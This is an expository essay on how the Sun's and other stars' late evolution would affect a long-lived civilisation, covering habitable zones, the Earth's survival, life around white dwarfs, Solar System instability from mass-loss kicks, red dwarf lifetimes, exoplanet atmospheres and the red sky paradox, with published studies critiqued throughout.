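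To choose a value of η, Esseldeurs and colleagues used L2 Puppis, an asymptotic giant branch star that began with 0.98 of the Sun's mass. Measurements of its dust imply that it loses a millionth of a solar mass a year, or η = 2.5. Measurements of its carbon monoxide imply about eighty times less, or η = 0.03, just under the threshold for the Earth's survival. The team took 0.05 as their reference value and concluded that the Earth will likely survive, but only the dust measurement clearly supports that.

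Pairs of stars provide a separate check on the friction, because tides make their orbits more circular over time. Around red giants, orbits have become circular faster than the new formula predicts, and the companion of π¹ Gruis, a star on the asymptotic giant branch, also has a surprisingly circular orbit. Both findings suggest that tides are stronger than the formula predicts, which would worsen the outlook for the Earth. Esseldeurs and colleagues report this evidence themselves, but point out that the tides that make an orbit circular are faster than those that would drag the Earth inwards, so the test may not apply to the Earth.

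Some planets orbit where theory predicts their stars should have engulfed them. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *The Survival Paradox of Close-In Planets Orbiting Red Clump Giants*, used the vibrations of three giant stars to show that they are fusing helium in their cores, so they must have passed the peak of the red giant stage. Each has a planet between 0.18 and 0.52 AU away, within the distance the star's surface is thought to have reached. The case is weaker for HD 12648 b because, under one treatment of the star's convection, the chance that the surface ever reached the planet's orbit falls to 43 per cent. Lin and colleagues suggest several explanations, including a merger of two stars and a planet that entered the star's outer layers and came out again, but they test none of them. All three planets are giants, the smallest at least 240 times as massive as the Earth, so their survival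 is little guide to whether the Earth could survive.

Whether the Earth survives matters less to a civilisation than it might seem, because a surviving Earth would be sterile. At the Sun's peak brightness, a planet at 1.5 AU would receive about 1,200 times the sunlight the Earth gets now. The simple temperature formula in Schröder and Smith's paper gives roughly 1,500 kelvin for such a planet, hot enough to melt many rocks, and they expect a "molten remnant". This ball of rock and metal would have the Earth's gravity, and a later civilisation might find it useful, but nobody could live on it during the giant stages.

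### Where the sunlight goes

The square-root rule gives the distance at which a habitat would receive as much sunlight as the Earth does today. The table applies this rule to the luminosities in Schröder and Smith's model. It also uses results from *Habitable Zones of Host Stars During the Post-MS Phase* (Guo, Zhang and Han, 2010), which calculates how long the Sun's habitable zone will cover each planet's orbit.

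| Stage | Luminosity (today = 1) | Distance with today's sunlight (AU) | Who is in the habitable zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of main sequence | 1.84 | 1.4 | Mars, for another 1.48 billion years |
| Climb to the red giant peak | up to 2,730 | up to 52 | Jupiter, for 175 million years, then more distant planets for shorter times |
| Core helium burning | 54 at the start | 7.3 | Saturn, for 137 million years |
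| Asymptotic giant branch | up to 2,090, and 4,170 in the last pulse | up to 46, then 65 | Uranus, for 5.5 million years |

Mars has the best prospects. Under the cautious limits, it enters the habitable zone a little over two billion years from now and could stay there for four to five billion years, about as long as the Earth has existed. This is a serious objection to the claim that the Solar System has nothing to offer after the Earth. Mars would still need an atmosphere, but a civilisation would have two billion years to work on that before the planet entered the zone.

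The giant stages offer much less time, and the Sun does not stay at its red giant peak long enough for any world to settle into a new climate. Core helium burning is the one steady period. Guo and colleagues put the habitable zone at 7.0 to 13.8 AU when it starts, and they suggest that Titan, Saturn's largest moon, could become "another Earth".

Which moons benefit depends on how much mass the Sun has lost by then. Guo and colleagues assumed that it still has 88 per cent of its present mass, which moves Saturn out to 10.9 AU, well inside their zone. With Schröder and Smith's 67 per cent, Saturn would be at 14.3 AU, just beyond the outer edge. Jupiter would be inside the zone at 7.8 AU, but so near the inner edge that it would fall outside if the Sun brightened by about a quarter. With the cautious limits, which end at 10 AU, Saturn misses the zone in either case. Current estimates of the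 Sun's mass loss are therefore too uncertain for a civilisation planning to live on Titan, though it would have several billion years to improve them.

Even in warm sunlight, Europa, Ganymede and Titan would not be much like the Earth. Each has less than 3 per cent of the Earth's mass and would struggle to hold on to warm air and water vapour. According to *A more comprehensive habitable zone for finding life on other planets* (2018), the strong winds of a giant star erode atmospheres throughout its system, and some worlds around stars like the Sun or hotter may have no habitable state at all during the giant phase. Part of the difficulty is that ice reflects most of the light that falls on it, so a frozen world needs strong sunlight to melt, and the dark water may then absorb too much. *Habitable Zones of Post-Main Sequence Stars* (Ramirez and Kaltenegger, 2016) included the loss of air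 in its models and still found that planets could stay in the habitable zone for between 200 million years, around the hottest stars studied, and nine billion years, around the coolest.

Guo and colleagues asked whether new life could begin on these moons. They noted that simple life may need as little as 100 million years to appear, so Titan's 137 million might be enough, while the 5.5 million years for Uranus would be too short. People who brought their own plants and machines would not have to wait for life to evolve. Titan would still be a temporary home, lasting roughly as long as the time since the early Cretaceous, and then the Sun would brighten again.

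Artificial habitats would not have to move with the habitable zone. A habitat that stayed 10 AU from the Sun would receive 27 times the Earth's present sunlight at the red giant peak, and a reflective shade could block 96 per cent of it. During core helium burning it would get about half the Earth's present sunlight, and mirrors twice the size of its windows would make up the difference. In the last thermal pulse it would need to block about 98 per cent of the sunlight. The habitat could therefore stay at that distance through all the giant stages, if it could also withstand the Sun's wind and adjust its orbit as the Sun lost mass. A civilisation could then avoid the repeated moves that led Hansen and Zuckerman to set this option aside, at least until the giant stages were over.

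### By the light of a white dwarf

Then the problem reverses, because a white dwarf gives very little light. At 10 AU from one with a thousandth of the Sun's present luminosity, mirrors would have to collect light from 100,000 times the area they lit to match the sunlight Earth receives now. Anyone relying on the white dwarf's light would need to move much closer.

By the square-root rule, a planet would receive about as much light as the Earth does if it orbited 0.03 AU from a white dwarf with 0.001 times the Sun's luminosity, or 0.01 AU from one with 0.0001 times. The second distance is 1.5 million kilometres, about four times the distance from the Earth to the Moon. A planet there would orbit in about twelve hours, probably with one side always facing the star.

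White dwarfs cool more slowly as they fade, so the zone moves inwards ever more slowly. In the simplest theory, the time a white dwarf takes to reach luminosity L is proportional to L^(−5/7). If the star is about 1.4 times as wide as the Earth, Christensen-Dalsgaard's figure of ten billion years to cool to 4,000 kelvin implies a luminosity of 0.001 after about one billion years and 0.0001 after about five billion. With the cautious limits for the zone, a planet at 0.03 AU stays inside it for about 700 million years, and a planet at 0.01 AU for about three billion. These figures are rough because real white dwarfs depart from this law, for instance by releasing extra heat as their cores crystallise. Even so, three billion years is several times longer than the Sun's two giant stages near their peaks combined, and about a billion years longer than the Earth's surface has left under the most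 generous estimates.

At 0.0001 of the Sun's present luminosity, the white dwarf would still emit about 4 × 10²² watts, roughly two billion times the power humanity uses now.

The zone will probably contain no planet, because the Sun will have filled that whole region as a red giant. In theory, white dwarfs should have planets only on wide orbits, beyond about 2 AU, but *Atmospheric Signatures of Common Envelope Evolution in White Dwarf Planets* (Jenkins, Vanderburg and colleagues, 2026) describes exceptions. The giant planet WD 1856 b orbits its white dwarf at 0.02 AU, and another white dwarf is drawing in gas that seems to come from an evaporating giant planet at 0.07 AU. More than a quarter of white dwarfs have traces of heavy elements on their surfaces, which match the remains of rocky bodies that fell in.

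A planet could have reached such a close orbit in two ways. After the giant stages, another planet or a distant companion star might have thrown it onto a long, thin orbit, which the white dwarf's tides then made small and round. Or the planet might have been inside the giant star and helped to blow away the star's outer layers before the planet could be destroyed. Jenkins and colleagues propose testing the second explanation by measuring the planet's brightness. A planet that passed through a star should have picked up gas and should now glow more brightly, by up to 9 per cent in the most favourable case and by less than 4 per cent under more modest assumptions.

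Starr (2026), in *Discovery of Post-Apocalyptic Planet Suggests Earth May Survive The Sun's Death*, reported that the James Webb Space Telescope had found WD 1856 b to be much hotter than astronomers expected. The headline overstates what the discovery implies for the Earth. WD 1856 b is a giant planet seven times as wide as its star, the star started out with about twice the Sun's mass, and neither of the planet's two proposed histories resembles the Earth's. Ryan MacDonald, one of the astronomers involved, told Starr that the Earth's fate is "borderline" and that Jupiter and Saturn "will almost certainly survive". WD 1856 b does show that an object can orbit 0.02 AU from a white dwarf for a long time, which is relevant to any plan to put one there.

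### Gertz's case for staying

John Gertz argues in *There's No Place Like Home (in Our Own Solar System)* (2020) that civilisations would stay with a dying star rather than travel to another. He considers biological beings around a Sun-like star, who would have billions of years of warning. They could move to the outer system, either in large habitats or on moons and asteroids. They might even widen their home planet's orbit and narrow it again later. Once the star had become a white dwarf, they could live almost anywhere in the system on power beamed from collectors close to it.

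In much of the paper, Gertz argues that moving to another star is close to impossible. A ship would have to carry a whole ecosystem for thousands of years and recycle everything perfectly, while its passengers kept their society stable and preserved their skills. They would then have to make a strange planet habitable, which could take hundreds of thousands of years. Gertz adds that no fleet could take everyone. He thinks only a rescue inside the home system would save the whole population and the rest of the living world.

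Schröder and Smith doubted that too. They considered "life rafts" that would drift slowly outwards as the Sun brightened, and concluded that cost and energy would limit them to a small part of the human population, which would cause political trouble. Both objections concern a single evacuation. Over hundreds of millions of years, though, a civilisation could move without transporting many people. If most births took place in the outer system, most of the population would live there after a few centuries.

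Habitats near the Sun would also face many of the problems that Gertz lists for starships. Their ecosystems could collapse, their governments could fail, and later generations could forget how to run the machines. Unlike starships, however, they could replace lost material from asteroids, and if one habitat failed, its neighbours could help or take over. Gertz's argument is therefore strongest for a large population spread over many habitats and much weaker for a single habitat.

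Gertz is less careful about the star itself. He places a red giant's habitable zone at 7 to 15 AU, which fits core helium burning but not the peaks in brightness before and after it, when the zone is several times further out. He hopes that deep groundwater might remain on the home planet for returning colonists, which seems unlikely on a planet hot enough to melt. He also warns that young white dwarfs, at 50,000 to 100,000 kelvin, give off so much deadly ultraviolet light that no zone around them would be habitable without a filter. This is right for young white dwarfs, but one with 0.0001 times the Sun's luminosity has a surface at about 5,000 kelvin, cooler than the Sun's today. If it had another source of power in the meantime, a civilisation could avoid most of the ultraviolet problem by staying further out for the first few billion years and then settling at 0.01 AU instead of the 0.03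 AU that Gertz suggests.

Gertz argues that if civilisations stay at home, the oldest ones should be living around red giants and white dwarfs, so astronomers should look there first. An object at 0.03 AU would pass in front of its white dwarf every 2.7 days, and an Earth-sized one would block about half the light. Only about 1.3 per cent of such objects would have orbits lined up with our view, so even if every white dwarf had one, astronomers would have to watch about a thousand to expect a dozen detections. He estimates that checking the nearest thousand would take about ten years of telescope time. The Kepler space telescope could have detected objects only 200 kilometres across and found none, but because so few orbits line up with our view, a small sample would show nothing even if such objects were common.

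### What the moves would cost

Gertz does not estimate how difficult it is to move around the Solar System. A rough measure is the change in speed that a spacecraft needs for the simplest kind of transfer, with one burn to leave an orbit and another to join the next.

Moving from the Earth's orbit out to 52 AU requires a total velocity change of about 15 kilometres per second and takes some 70 years. Moving back to 7 AU for core helium burning requires about 5 kilometres per second more, as does moving out again on the asymptotic giant branch. For comparison, Voyager 1 is leaving the Solar System at about 17 kilometres per second. Moving a city is far harder than moving a probe, but a civilisation would have millions of years to do it and could use shades to avoid most of these trips.

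Moving in to a white dwarf would take much more fuel. An object falling towards it from the outer system would be travelling at about 310 kilometres per second when it reached 0.01 AU, and would have to slow to about 220 to stay there. Including the burn that starts the fall, the total change in speed is nearly 100 kilometres per second. A ship capable of that could instead speed up to 47 kilometres per second, cross to the nearest star in about 27,000 years and stop there. The last move inside the Solar System would therefore take at least as much fuel as a slow voyage out of it, but it would be over within decades, and the travellers would stay near sunlight, supplies and other people. Sails pushed by light could also provide some of the change in speed while the Sun was still bright.

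The civilisation could avoid this trip too. It could leave its people in the outer system and send only power collectors inwards, as Gertz suggests, or run on fusion fuel from the giant planets.

### Will the outer planets stay put?

All of these plans assume that the outer Solar System remains stable. Until recently astronomers had little reason to doubt this. Left alone, the four giant planets would keep their present arrangement for about 10¹⁸ years. Even with the Sun's mass loss and passing stars, a 2020 estimate put its lifetime at 30 to 100 billion years.

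That confidence depended on the assumption that the dying Sun sheds its gas smoothly, but measurements of wide pairs of stars suggest that it may not. Data from the European Gaia satellite show that very widely separated pairs are rarer when one star is a white dwarf, as if something had pushed the stars apart. *White dwarfs in wide binaries* (Hwang and Zakamska, 2025) describes earlier models that explained this with a typical kick of about 0.75 kilometres per second as the white dwarf forms. The paper's own fits depended much less on the exact speed of the kick than on how long the star takes to lose its mass, so the binaries point to a kick but do not closely constrain its speed.

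Fuller (2026), in *White Dwarf Kicks via Episodic Mass Ejection from Red Giant Stars*, offers a cause. The outer layers of a giant churn and pulse, and now and then they throw out a large plume of gas in one direction. Each plume carries about a ten-thousandth of the Sun's mass, or some 33 Earths, and pushes the star the other way at a few metres per second. The pushes point in random directions, so they mostly cancel. After N of them, the star's speed has grown only by a factor of about √N. For 10,000 plumes of 5 metres per second each, that gives

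√10,000 × 5 m/s = 500 m/s,

which is close to the speed that the binaries suggest. Fuller warns that the mass of a plume is uncertain by about a factor of ten, and the final speed varies with its square root.

Two journalists, Lea (2026) in *Our sun is destined to 'kick and spit' its way* and Thompson (2026) in *A Star's Death Throes Involves a Lot of Kicking*, covered this model before Fuller's paper appeared. Thompson names Fuller as the model's author. Neither article is about the planets. Even a kick of 500 metres per second is too slow to separate the Sun from its planets, since Neptune will still orbit at about 3 kilometres per second after the Sun has lost its gas.

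The kick endangers planets mainly by changing their orbits relative to one another. *Contribution of White Dwarf Formation Kicks to the Free-Floating Planet Population* (Stephan and Stassun, 2026) models the effect of a single kick on known planetary systems. The kick directly ejected only about 1 per cent of the planets, but it made at least 40 per cent of the systems with several distant planets unstable. According to *The Dynamics of Planetary Ejection* (2026), a review that summarises these results, the instabilities ejected a planet within five million years in about 40 to 50 per cent of the known systems whose planets the dying star would not swallow.

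Batygin, Fuller and Adams (2026), in *Terminal instability of the Solar System triggered by stochastic solar mass loss*, then tested the Solar System. When they removed the Sun's mass smoothly, the giant planets' orbits grew by a factor of 1.85 and kept their proportions, and the system stayed stable for the three billion years they simulated. It also stayed stable when the Sun lost mass in sudden bursts that were the same in every direction. The instability therefore depends on the kicks from lopsided mass loss.

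When each plume carried a ten-thousandth of the Sun's mass, the simulated Sun received about 4,600 kicks, typically of 7 metres per second. With kicks throughout both giant stages, the orbits of at least two planets crossed in 37 of 48 runs before the Sun finished losing mass. In 19 of the 48, planets had been scattered or lost by the time the white dwarf formed. In one run Saturn was lost within a few million years, and in others Uranus and Neptune swapped places. After three billion more years, 96 per cent of these systems had become unstable. The figure was 83 per cent when the kicks happened only on the asymptotic giant branch, where the evidence for them is better.

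Tangermann (2026) reported this work under the headline *Our Solar System Is Unstable and Doomed for Destruction*, which could mislead readers into thinking the planets are in danger now. The instability that Batygin and colleagues describe begins more than seven billion years from now.

The amount of disruption depends on the size of the plumes. When the plumes were at least 300 times smaller, no more than about 2 per cent of the simulated systems broke up. Batygin and colleagues argue that even the gentlest kick consistent with the binaries, 0.25 kilometres per second, implies plumes large enough to cause serious disruption. Their argument relies on Fuller's model, in which many independent plumes produce the kick. A kick with a different cause could be nearly as disruptive, since 83 per cent of the systems became unstable when the Sun received its whole kick at once, compared with 92 per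 cent when the same kick was spread over thousands of plumes. The prediction therefore depends mainly on whether stars like the Sun receive kicks of several hundred metres per second, and the evidence for that comes from binaries whose white dwarfs mostly formed from stars heavier than the Sun. Batygin and colleagues expect the Sun's kick to be towards the lower end of the range.

MacDonald's claim that Jupiter and Saturn will almost certainly survive the Sun's death is still reasonable if it means that the Sun will not swallow them, but whether they will stay in orbit is now much less certain. Titan's warm period comes before the asymptotic giant branch, so kicks that happen only on that branch would come too late to affect it. If the kicks begin earlier, a few of the simulated systems are already unstable while the Sun is a red giant with 89 per cent of its present mass.

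A civilisation in habitats would be less exposed than one living on moons, because it could steer. Cancelling all 4,600 kicks one by one would take about 32 kilometres per second of speed changes per habitat, spread over a very long time, while following the Sun's final drift would take only about half a kilometre per second. The planets would be a larger danger, because giant planets on crossing orbits scatter asteroids, comets and moons, and some of that debris falls into the star. Batygin and colleagues suggest that late disruptions of this kind explain the rocky material on the surfaces of many white dwarfs. Anyone living 0.01 AU from the white dwarf would be in the debris's path.

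## Civilisations around heavier and lighter stars

The dates given so far apply only to the Sun and the Earth. A civilisation around another star would face different ones, and most stars are much lighter than the Sun. Haqq-Misra and Fauchez (2022), in *Galactic settlement of low-mass stars as a resolution to the Fermi paradox*, state that 73 per cent of stars are red dwarfs, 13 per cent are K dwarfs and 6 per cent are G stars, the Sun's type.

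### Five host stars

The table runs from an F star, the type just heavier and hotter than the Sun's, down to one of the lightest red dwarfs. All times are in billions of years. The simple rule is 10 × M^(−2.5). The last column gives how long an Earth-like planet can stay in the habitable zone before the zone's inner edge moves out past its orbit.

| Star's mass (Sun = 1) | Type | Main sequence, simple rule | Main sequence, detailed work | Earth-like planet in the habitable zone |
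|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | F star | 5.2 | about 5 | 3 to 4.4 |
| 1.0 | G star | 10 | 10 to 10.9 | 6.3 to 7.8 |
| 0.7 | K dwarf | 24 | 40 | 9 to 14 |
| 0.3 | red dwarf | 200 | 300 or more | 11 to 55 |
| 0.1 | red dwarf | 3,200 | over 6,000 | over 1,000 |

Most of the detailed lifetimes come from *Habitable Zone Lifetimes of Exoplanets around Main Sequence Stars*, by Rushby, Claire and colleagues, who fitted published stellar models and divided each star's fuel by its luminosity. Their fits stop at 1.2 solar masses, so the lifetime for 1.3 solar masses is a slight extrapolation. Their lifetime of 297 billion years for 0.3 solar masses is probably too short, because they assumed that every star burns the same share of its hydrogen as the Sun. At 0.2 solar masses, their method gives 436 billion years, while a full model of the star gives about a trillion.

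Estimates of how long a planet stays in the habitable zone are rougher. Rushby and colleagues calculated when the zone's inner edge would reach a planet's orbit as its star brightened and the zone moved outwards. They used two methods, one that moved the zone at a steady rate and one that followed stellar models for the first 12 billion years. The Earth leaves the zone in 1.75 billion years by the first method, which they suspect is too early, and in 3.25 billion years by the second, which they suspect is too late. Neither method includes the carbon cycle.

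The figures for 0.7 solar masses come from HD 40307 g, a possible planet of a star with 0.77 solar masses. The row for 0.3 uses the orbits of two proposed planets of Gliese 581, a star of 0.31 solar masses, and the numbers hold for those orbits whether or not the planets exist. The inner orbit leaves the habitable zone after 11 to 23 billion years and the outer one after 42 to 55 billion, so a planet's starting position can matter as much as its star. In an extreme case, Rushby and colleagues estimate that HD 85512 b would have left the zone after 1.8 billion years, even with clouds over half its surface. Its star has about 0.67 solar masses, is some 5.6 billion years old and will stay on the main sequence for tens of billions of years more.

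### Why the lightest stars outlast the rule

The simple rule assumes that a star burns about a tenth of its mass. This is right for the Sun, where helium stays in the core and hydrogen from the outer layers never reaches the core. In stars below about 0.35 solar masses, rising hot gas and sinking cool gas mix the whole star. *The Habitability of Planets Orbiting M-dwarf Stars* (2016) notes that this mixing lets such stars burn nearly all of their hydrogen.

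Laughlin, Bodenheimer and Adams (1997), in *The End of the Main Sequence*, modelled the whole life of a star of 0.1 solar masses. The star takes two billion years to contract and settle on the main sequence, where it shines with 0.0004 of the Sun's luminosity. Mixing then keeps its composition almost uniform as it turns hydrogen into helium. After 5.7 trillion years, only 16 per cent of its mass is still hydrogen, its luminosity has risen to 0.003 of the Sun's, and the mixing stops at the centre. The star shrinks and heats up until its surface is about as hot as the Sun's, but its luminosity never exceeds about 1 per cent of the Sun's. It ends as a helium white dwarf, with little more than 1 per cent of its mass left as hydrogen.

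The star burns for somewhat more than 6 trillion years in total. Although it burns ten times the usual share of its fuel, it lives only about twice as long as the simple rule predicts, because it grows roughly seven times brighter as it uses up its hydrogen. *The Habitability of Planets Orbiting M-dwarf Stars* attributes a figure of 12 trillion years to Laughlin and colleagues, but their paper gives about 10 trillion even for the lightest possible star, at 0.08 solar masses.

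That brightening also limits how long a planet can stay in the habitable zone. Under the cautious limits, starlight is about twice as strong at the inner edge as at the outer edge. A planet that started near the outer edge would therefore leave the zone when the star had doubled in brightness, which takes between two and three trillion years in this model. A planet that started halfway across would stay in the zone for more than a trillion years.

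Stars below 0.16 solar masses never become red giants, so their planets face no equivalent of the Sun's giant stages. A star of 0.16 solar masses instead brightens late in its life, from 0.10 to 0.27 of the Sun's luminosity over 5.5 billion years. Laughlin and colleagues point out that planets frozen for trillions of years might then stay warm long enough to develop life.

Their models leave out the gas that red dwarfs lose in stellar winds, which could add up over trillions of years. They argue that the loss is probably small because red dwarfs make a lot of helium-3, and heavy winds would have spread more of it through interstellar space than astronomers find there.

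### An F star and evolution at the Earth's pace

The Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce a technological civilisation. If the Sun brightens steadily, the Earth spends 58 per cent of the Sun's main-sequence lifetime in the habitable zone. A star with 1.3 solar masses has a main-sequence lifetime of five billion years, and the same share of that is 2.9 billion. If evolution took as long on a planet of such a star as it did on the Earth, the planet would become uninhabitable 1.6 billion years before a civilisation appeared.

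*Constraints on Climate and Habitability for Earth-like Exoplanets* (2017) is more generous. F stars give off bluer light, which air scatters more strongly and water vapour absorbs less, so a planet can stay temperate over a wider range of starlight. The paper compares an F star that lasts 6.4 billion years with a G star that lasts 10.9 billion, and finds that the F star's planet stays habitable for only 10 to 20 per cent less time than the G star's. The same advantage at 1.3 solar masses would give a planet 3.9 to 4.4 billion years, still slightly too few. A planet that began far out in the zone might stay habitable until the star left the main sequence, which would leave a civilisation half a billion years at most. At 1.2 solar masses, the estimate rises to 5.0 to 5.6 billion years, and a civilisation would have up to about a billion years before it had to act.

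Evolution need not keep to the Earth's timetable, however. Lingam and Loeb (2018), in *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life*, treat it as a series of n hard steps, each of which is unlikely to happen at all while the planet is habitable. In this model, the average date of the last step, on the planets where it happens, is

n / (n + 1) × habitable time.

The Earth's habitable time is estimated at 5.5 billion years, and people appeared after about 4.5 billion, which makes the number of steps, n, about 4.5. The model uses five steps.

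The chance of completing five such steps grows with the fifth power of the time available. An F star's planet with 4.4 billion habitable years would have about a third of the Earth's chance of producing intelligent life, and one with 2.9 billion years would have about 4 per cent of the Earth's chance. Civilisations around F stars would be rare, but those that did arise would on average have a sixth of the habitable time left, or between 0.5 and 0.7 billion years. They would have to deal with their star's ageing sooner than anyone on Earth will. The model is based on a single example, and Lingam and Loeb acknowledge that evolution may not work this way. If each step is likely but slow, intelligent life mainly needs enough time, and the longest-lived stars are the best places for it.

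Much heavier stars are poor candidates under either model. Above 1.6 solar masses, the main sequence lasts less than two billion years. Nandal and Loeb (2026), in *Habitable Zones Around Massive Stars*, calculated that a star of nine solar masses has a habitable zone for about 30 million years, between roughly 70 and 130 AU. By 15 solar masses, stars have no habitable zone on the main sequence, because radiation and wind would strip the air from an Earth-like planet anywhere that was warm enough.

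### A red dwarf and a deadline that has never arrived

No red dwarf has had time to leave the main sequence in the universe's roughly 13.8 billion years. Adams and Laughlin, in *A Dying Universe*, put the minimum mass for a star to have done so at 0.8 solar masses, and estimate that about 80 per cent of all stars ever formed are too light to have aged significantly. Stellar ageing will not force a civilisation around one of the lightest red dwarfs to leave for trillions of years.

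A planet near the inner edge of the habitable zone could still leave it much sooner. Gliese 667 Cc orbits a red dwarf of 0.31 solar masses, just outside the inner edge. Rushby and colleagues estimate its time in the zone at 1.5 billion years with their steady method and 15.9 billion with their other method, and they could not satisfactorily explain the difference.

A long-lived star is useful only if its planet also stays habitable, and red dwarfs expose their planets to harsh conditions from the beginning. They are much brighter while contracting towards the main sequence than later. According to Kipping's *Formulation & Resolutions of the Red Sky Paradox* (2021), this phase lasts 200 million years for the heavier red dwarfs and 2.5 billion for the lightest. *The Abundance of Belatedly Habitable Planets* (2023) concludes that most planets now in red dwarfs' habitable zones were at first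 too close to their stars to be in the zone, and may have dried out before it reached them.

The habitable zone is also very close to the star. For a star of 0.1 solar masses, it lies around 0.02 AU away, where flares and stellar wind can wear away a planet's atmosphere.

### Do their planets still have air?

Astronomers can now test this on real planets. The James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) can measure how much heat a planet gives off by comparing the system's light just before the planet passes behind its star with the light while the planet is hidden. Air carries heat to the night side, and carbon dioxide absorbs some of the heat the planet gives off, so a planet with a thick atmosphere looks cooler than bare rock. Rathcke and Buchhave (2026), in *Detecting atmospheres in the presence of stellar contamination*, review these measurements for rocky planets of red dwarfs and report that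 they overwhelmingly fit dark, bare rock. The most intriguing exception is LHS 1478 b, which looks cooler than expected, and there are tentative signs of volcanic gas around a smaller planet, L 98-59 b.

Another method uses the starlight that passes through a planet's air when the planet crosses in front of the star. Rathcke and Buchhave applied it to TRAPPIST-1 c, one of seven rocky planets around a very small red dwarf. The star's spots and flares can change the light in ways that look like the effects of gases, and flares occurred near or during two of the four crossings they observed. To find out how often the star alone produces a false signal, they ran the same analysis on 100 sets of four crossings by TRAPPIST-1 b, which they take to be airless.

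Observations have found no atmosphere on TRAPPIST-1 c. They rule out a cloudless carbon dioxide atmosphere with at least a tenth of the Earth's surface pressure, and a nitrogen atmosphere as thick as the Earth's with 1 per cent carbon dioxide. A thinner atmosphere remains possible. *Coupled Photochemical-Climate Modeling of Plausible Tenuous Outgassed Atmospheres on the TRAPPIST-1 Planets* (2026) finds that most present observations cannot rule out atmospheres below a tenth of the Earth's pressure. Water will be harder to find than carbon dioxide, because the star also contains water vapour, whose signal does not average away with more observations.

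TRAPPIST-1 c is too close to its star to be in the habitable zone, so observations of it reveal little about the planets further out. Three of the system's seven planets are in the zone, and astronomers have concentrated on one of them, TRAPPIST-1 e. *JWST-TST DREAMS* (2025) reports four of its crossings in front of the star, which rule out an atmosphere made mostly of hydrogen, though such an atmosphere would not have been much like the Earth's. *JWST TRAPPIST-1 e/b Program* (2025) describes an attempt to remove the star's signal by using the airless planet b, which crosses at nearly the same time. In the example it gives, the corrected light fits a flat line better than the original did. A flat line could mean bare rock, but a thin atmosphere would also look flat with so few observations.

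The best hope for an atmosphere was LHS 1140 b, a planet of 5.6 Earth masses in the habitable zone of an old red dwarf. Its strong gravity and quiet star should help it keep its air. *Helium escaping from the atmosphere of a nearby rocky exoplanet* (2026) reported helium streaming off the planet during one crossing in front of its star, but none during a crossing in 2025. Three analyses of JWST data followed within weeks: *No Helium Detected in LHS 1140 b from Four JWST NIRISS/SOSS Transits* (2026), *Strict Limits on Helium Absorption from LHS 1140 b* (2026) and *No Persistent Helium Absorption in LHS 1140 b* (2026). None found persistent helium, but all three used the same four crossings, so they count as one new set of observations. The first suggests that the original detection may be spurious, although the data could still fit a planet that releases detectable helium in half of its crossings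 or fewer.

Astronomers have not confirmed an atmosphere on any rocky planet in a red dwarf's habitable zone, but they have strong evidence of missing atmospheres only for hotter planets closer to their stars. Even if most red dwarf planets prove airless, that would mainly make life less likely to begin there, because a civilisation in sealed habitats would need shielding and energy but not an outside atmosphere.

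### Planets that cool before their stars do

A planet that kept its air would still depend on its internal heat, because the carbonate-silicate cycle needs active volcanism and moving plates, as Rushby and colleagues stress. If the volcanoes stop, nothing replaces the carbon dioxide that weathering removes. Unlike the Sun, a red dwarf brightens too slowly to make up for the lost greenhouse effect, so its planet would tend to freeze.

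When this happens depends on the planet's size and make-up. Mars already has too little internal activity to drive such a cycle, and Rushby and colleagues describe an unresolved dispute about whether rocky planets heavier than the Earth have moving plates. Radioactive decay sets a rough limit. Thorium-232, the longest-lived of the elements that heat the Earth's interior, has a half-life of 14 billion years. After 100 billion years, less than 1 per cent of it would remain, and almost no uranium or radioactive potassium. A star of 0.3 solar masses would then be at most a third of the way through its main sequence, and one of 0.1 solar masses less than a fiftieth. Tides from the star or from neighbouring planets could keep some interiors warm for longer.

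A civilisation could quite easily replace the volcanoes' carbon dioxide. This would take a modest industry, as it would on the Earth, and far fewer resources than moving to another star.

### The red sky paradox

Red dwarfs are common and long-lived, yet the only civilisation we know of orbits a yellow star. Kipping calls this the red sky paradox. He counts all stars of types F to K as Sun-like. Red dwarfs are about five times as numerous as these stars, and their average main-sequence lifetime is 651 billion years, compared with 31 billion for the Sun-like group.

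Kipping supposes that intelligent life appears on a habitable planet at a steady rate of λ times per billion years. The chance that it appears within a time T is then 1 − e^(−λT). This avoids a mistake that Kipping finds in earlier work, which multiplied the chance by the star's lifetime. A planet with a 5 per cent chance would then have a 500 per cent chance around a star that lived 100 times as long. If both kinds of star are equally likely to have habitable planets, the share of civilisations around Sun-like stars is

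(1 − e^(−31λ)) / [(1 − e^(−31λ)) + 4.97 × (1 − e^(−651λ))].

If λ is large, life appears nearly everywhere and the share is one in six, but the share falls to about one in a hundred if λ is very small.

Kipping's first answer is that we are unusual. He finds the one-in-a-hundred version unsatisfying, and thinks the one-in-six version makes the Fermi paradox worse because the galaxy would be full of civilisations. He also argues that rapid emergence fits poorly with how late people appeared on Earth. This last argument is weak because, by his own estimate, Earth's history gives even odds that λ is above 0.26, a value at which the formula still gives one in six. The share falls to one in twenty only when λ is 0.01, and to about one in eighty when λ is 0.001, or one civilisation per planet every trillion years.

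The longer odds also depend on counting civilisations that do not exist yet. No red dwarf is more than 13.8 billion years old, about the age of the oldest K dwarfs, so among civilisations that have already arisen, red dwarfs' advantage is mostly their number, roughly five to one. We are a one-in-a-hundred case only if we should think of ourselves as a random pick from all the civilisations that will ever live. On any version of this first answer, most civilisations begin around red dwarfs, and their stars give them no reason to leave for a very long time.

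In Kipping's other answers, red dwarfs are worse places for intelligent life. It might arise there at less than a hundredth of the rate around Sun-like stars, perhaps because of flares or because many of the planets keep one side permanently towards the star. Most civilisations would then begin around Sun-like stars. Lingam and Loeb reach a similar result. Assuming five hard steps, and allowing for the loss of air and for the ultraviolet light that early chemistry may need, they expect K dwarfs to have the most planets with detectable microbes, but stars of the Sun's mass to have the most with detectable technology. Most civilisations would then have a deadline within a few billion years, as people on Earth do.

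Red dwarf planets might instead stay habitable for too short a time. Kipping calculates that the paradox disappears if their habitable window is less than a fifth of that around Sun-like stars, or about six billion years. The star's bright early phase could ruin the planets that later lie in the habitable zone, while planets further out would be warm only until the star dimmed. Any civilisation that arose on one of those outer planets would still face a deadline, because the dimming star would leave the planet too cold within 2.5 billion years of the star's formation.

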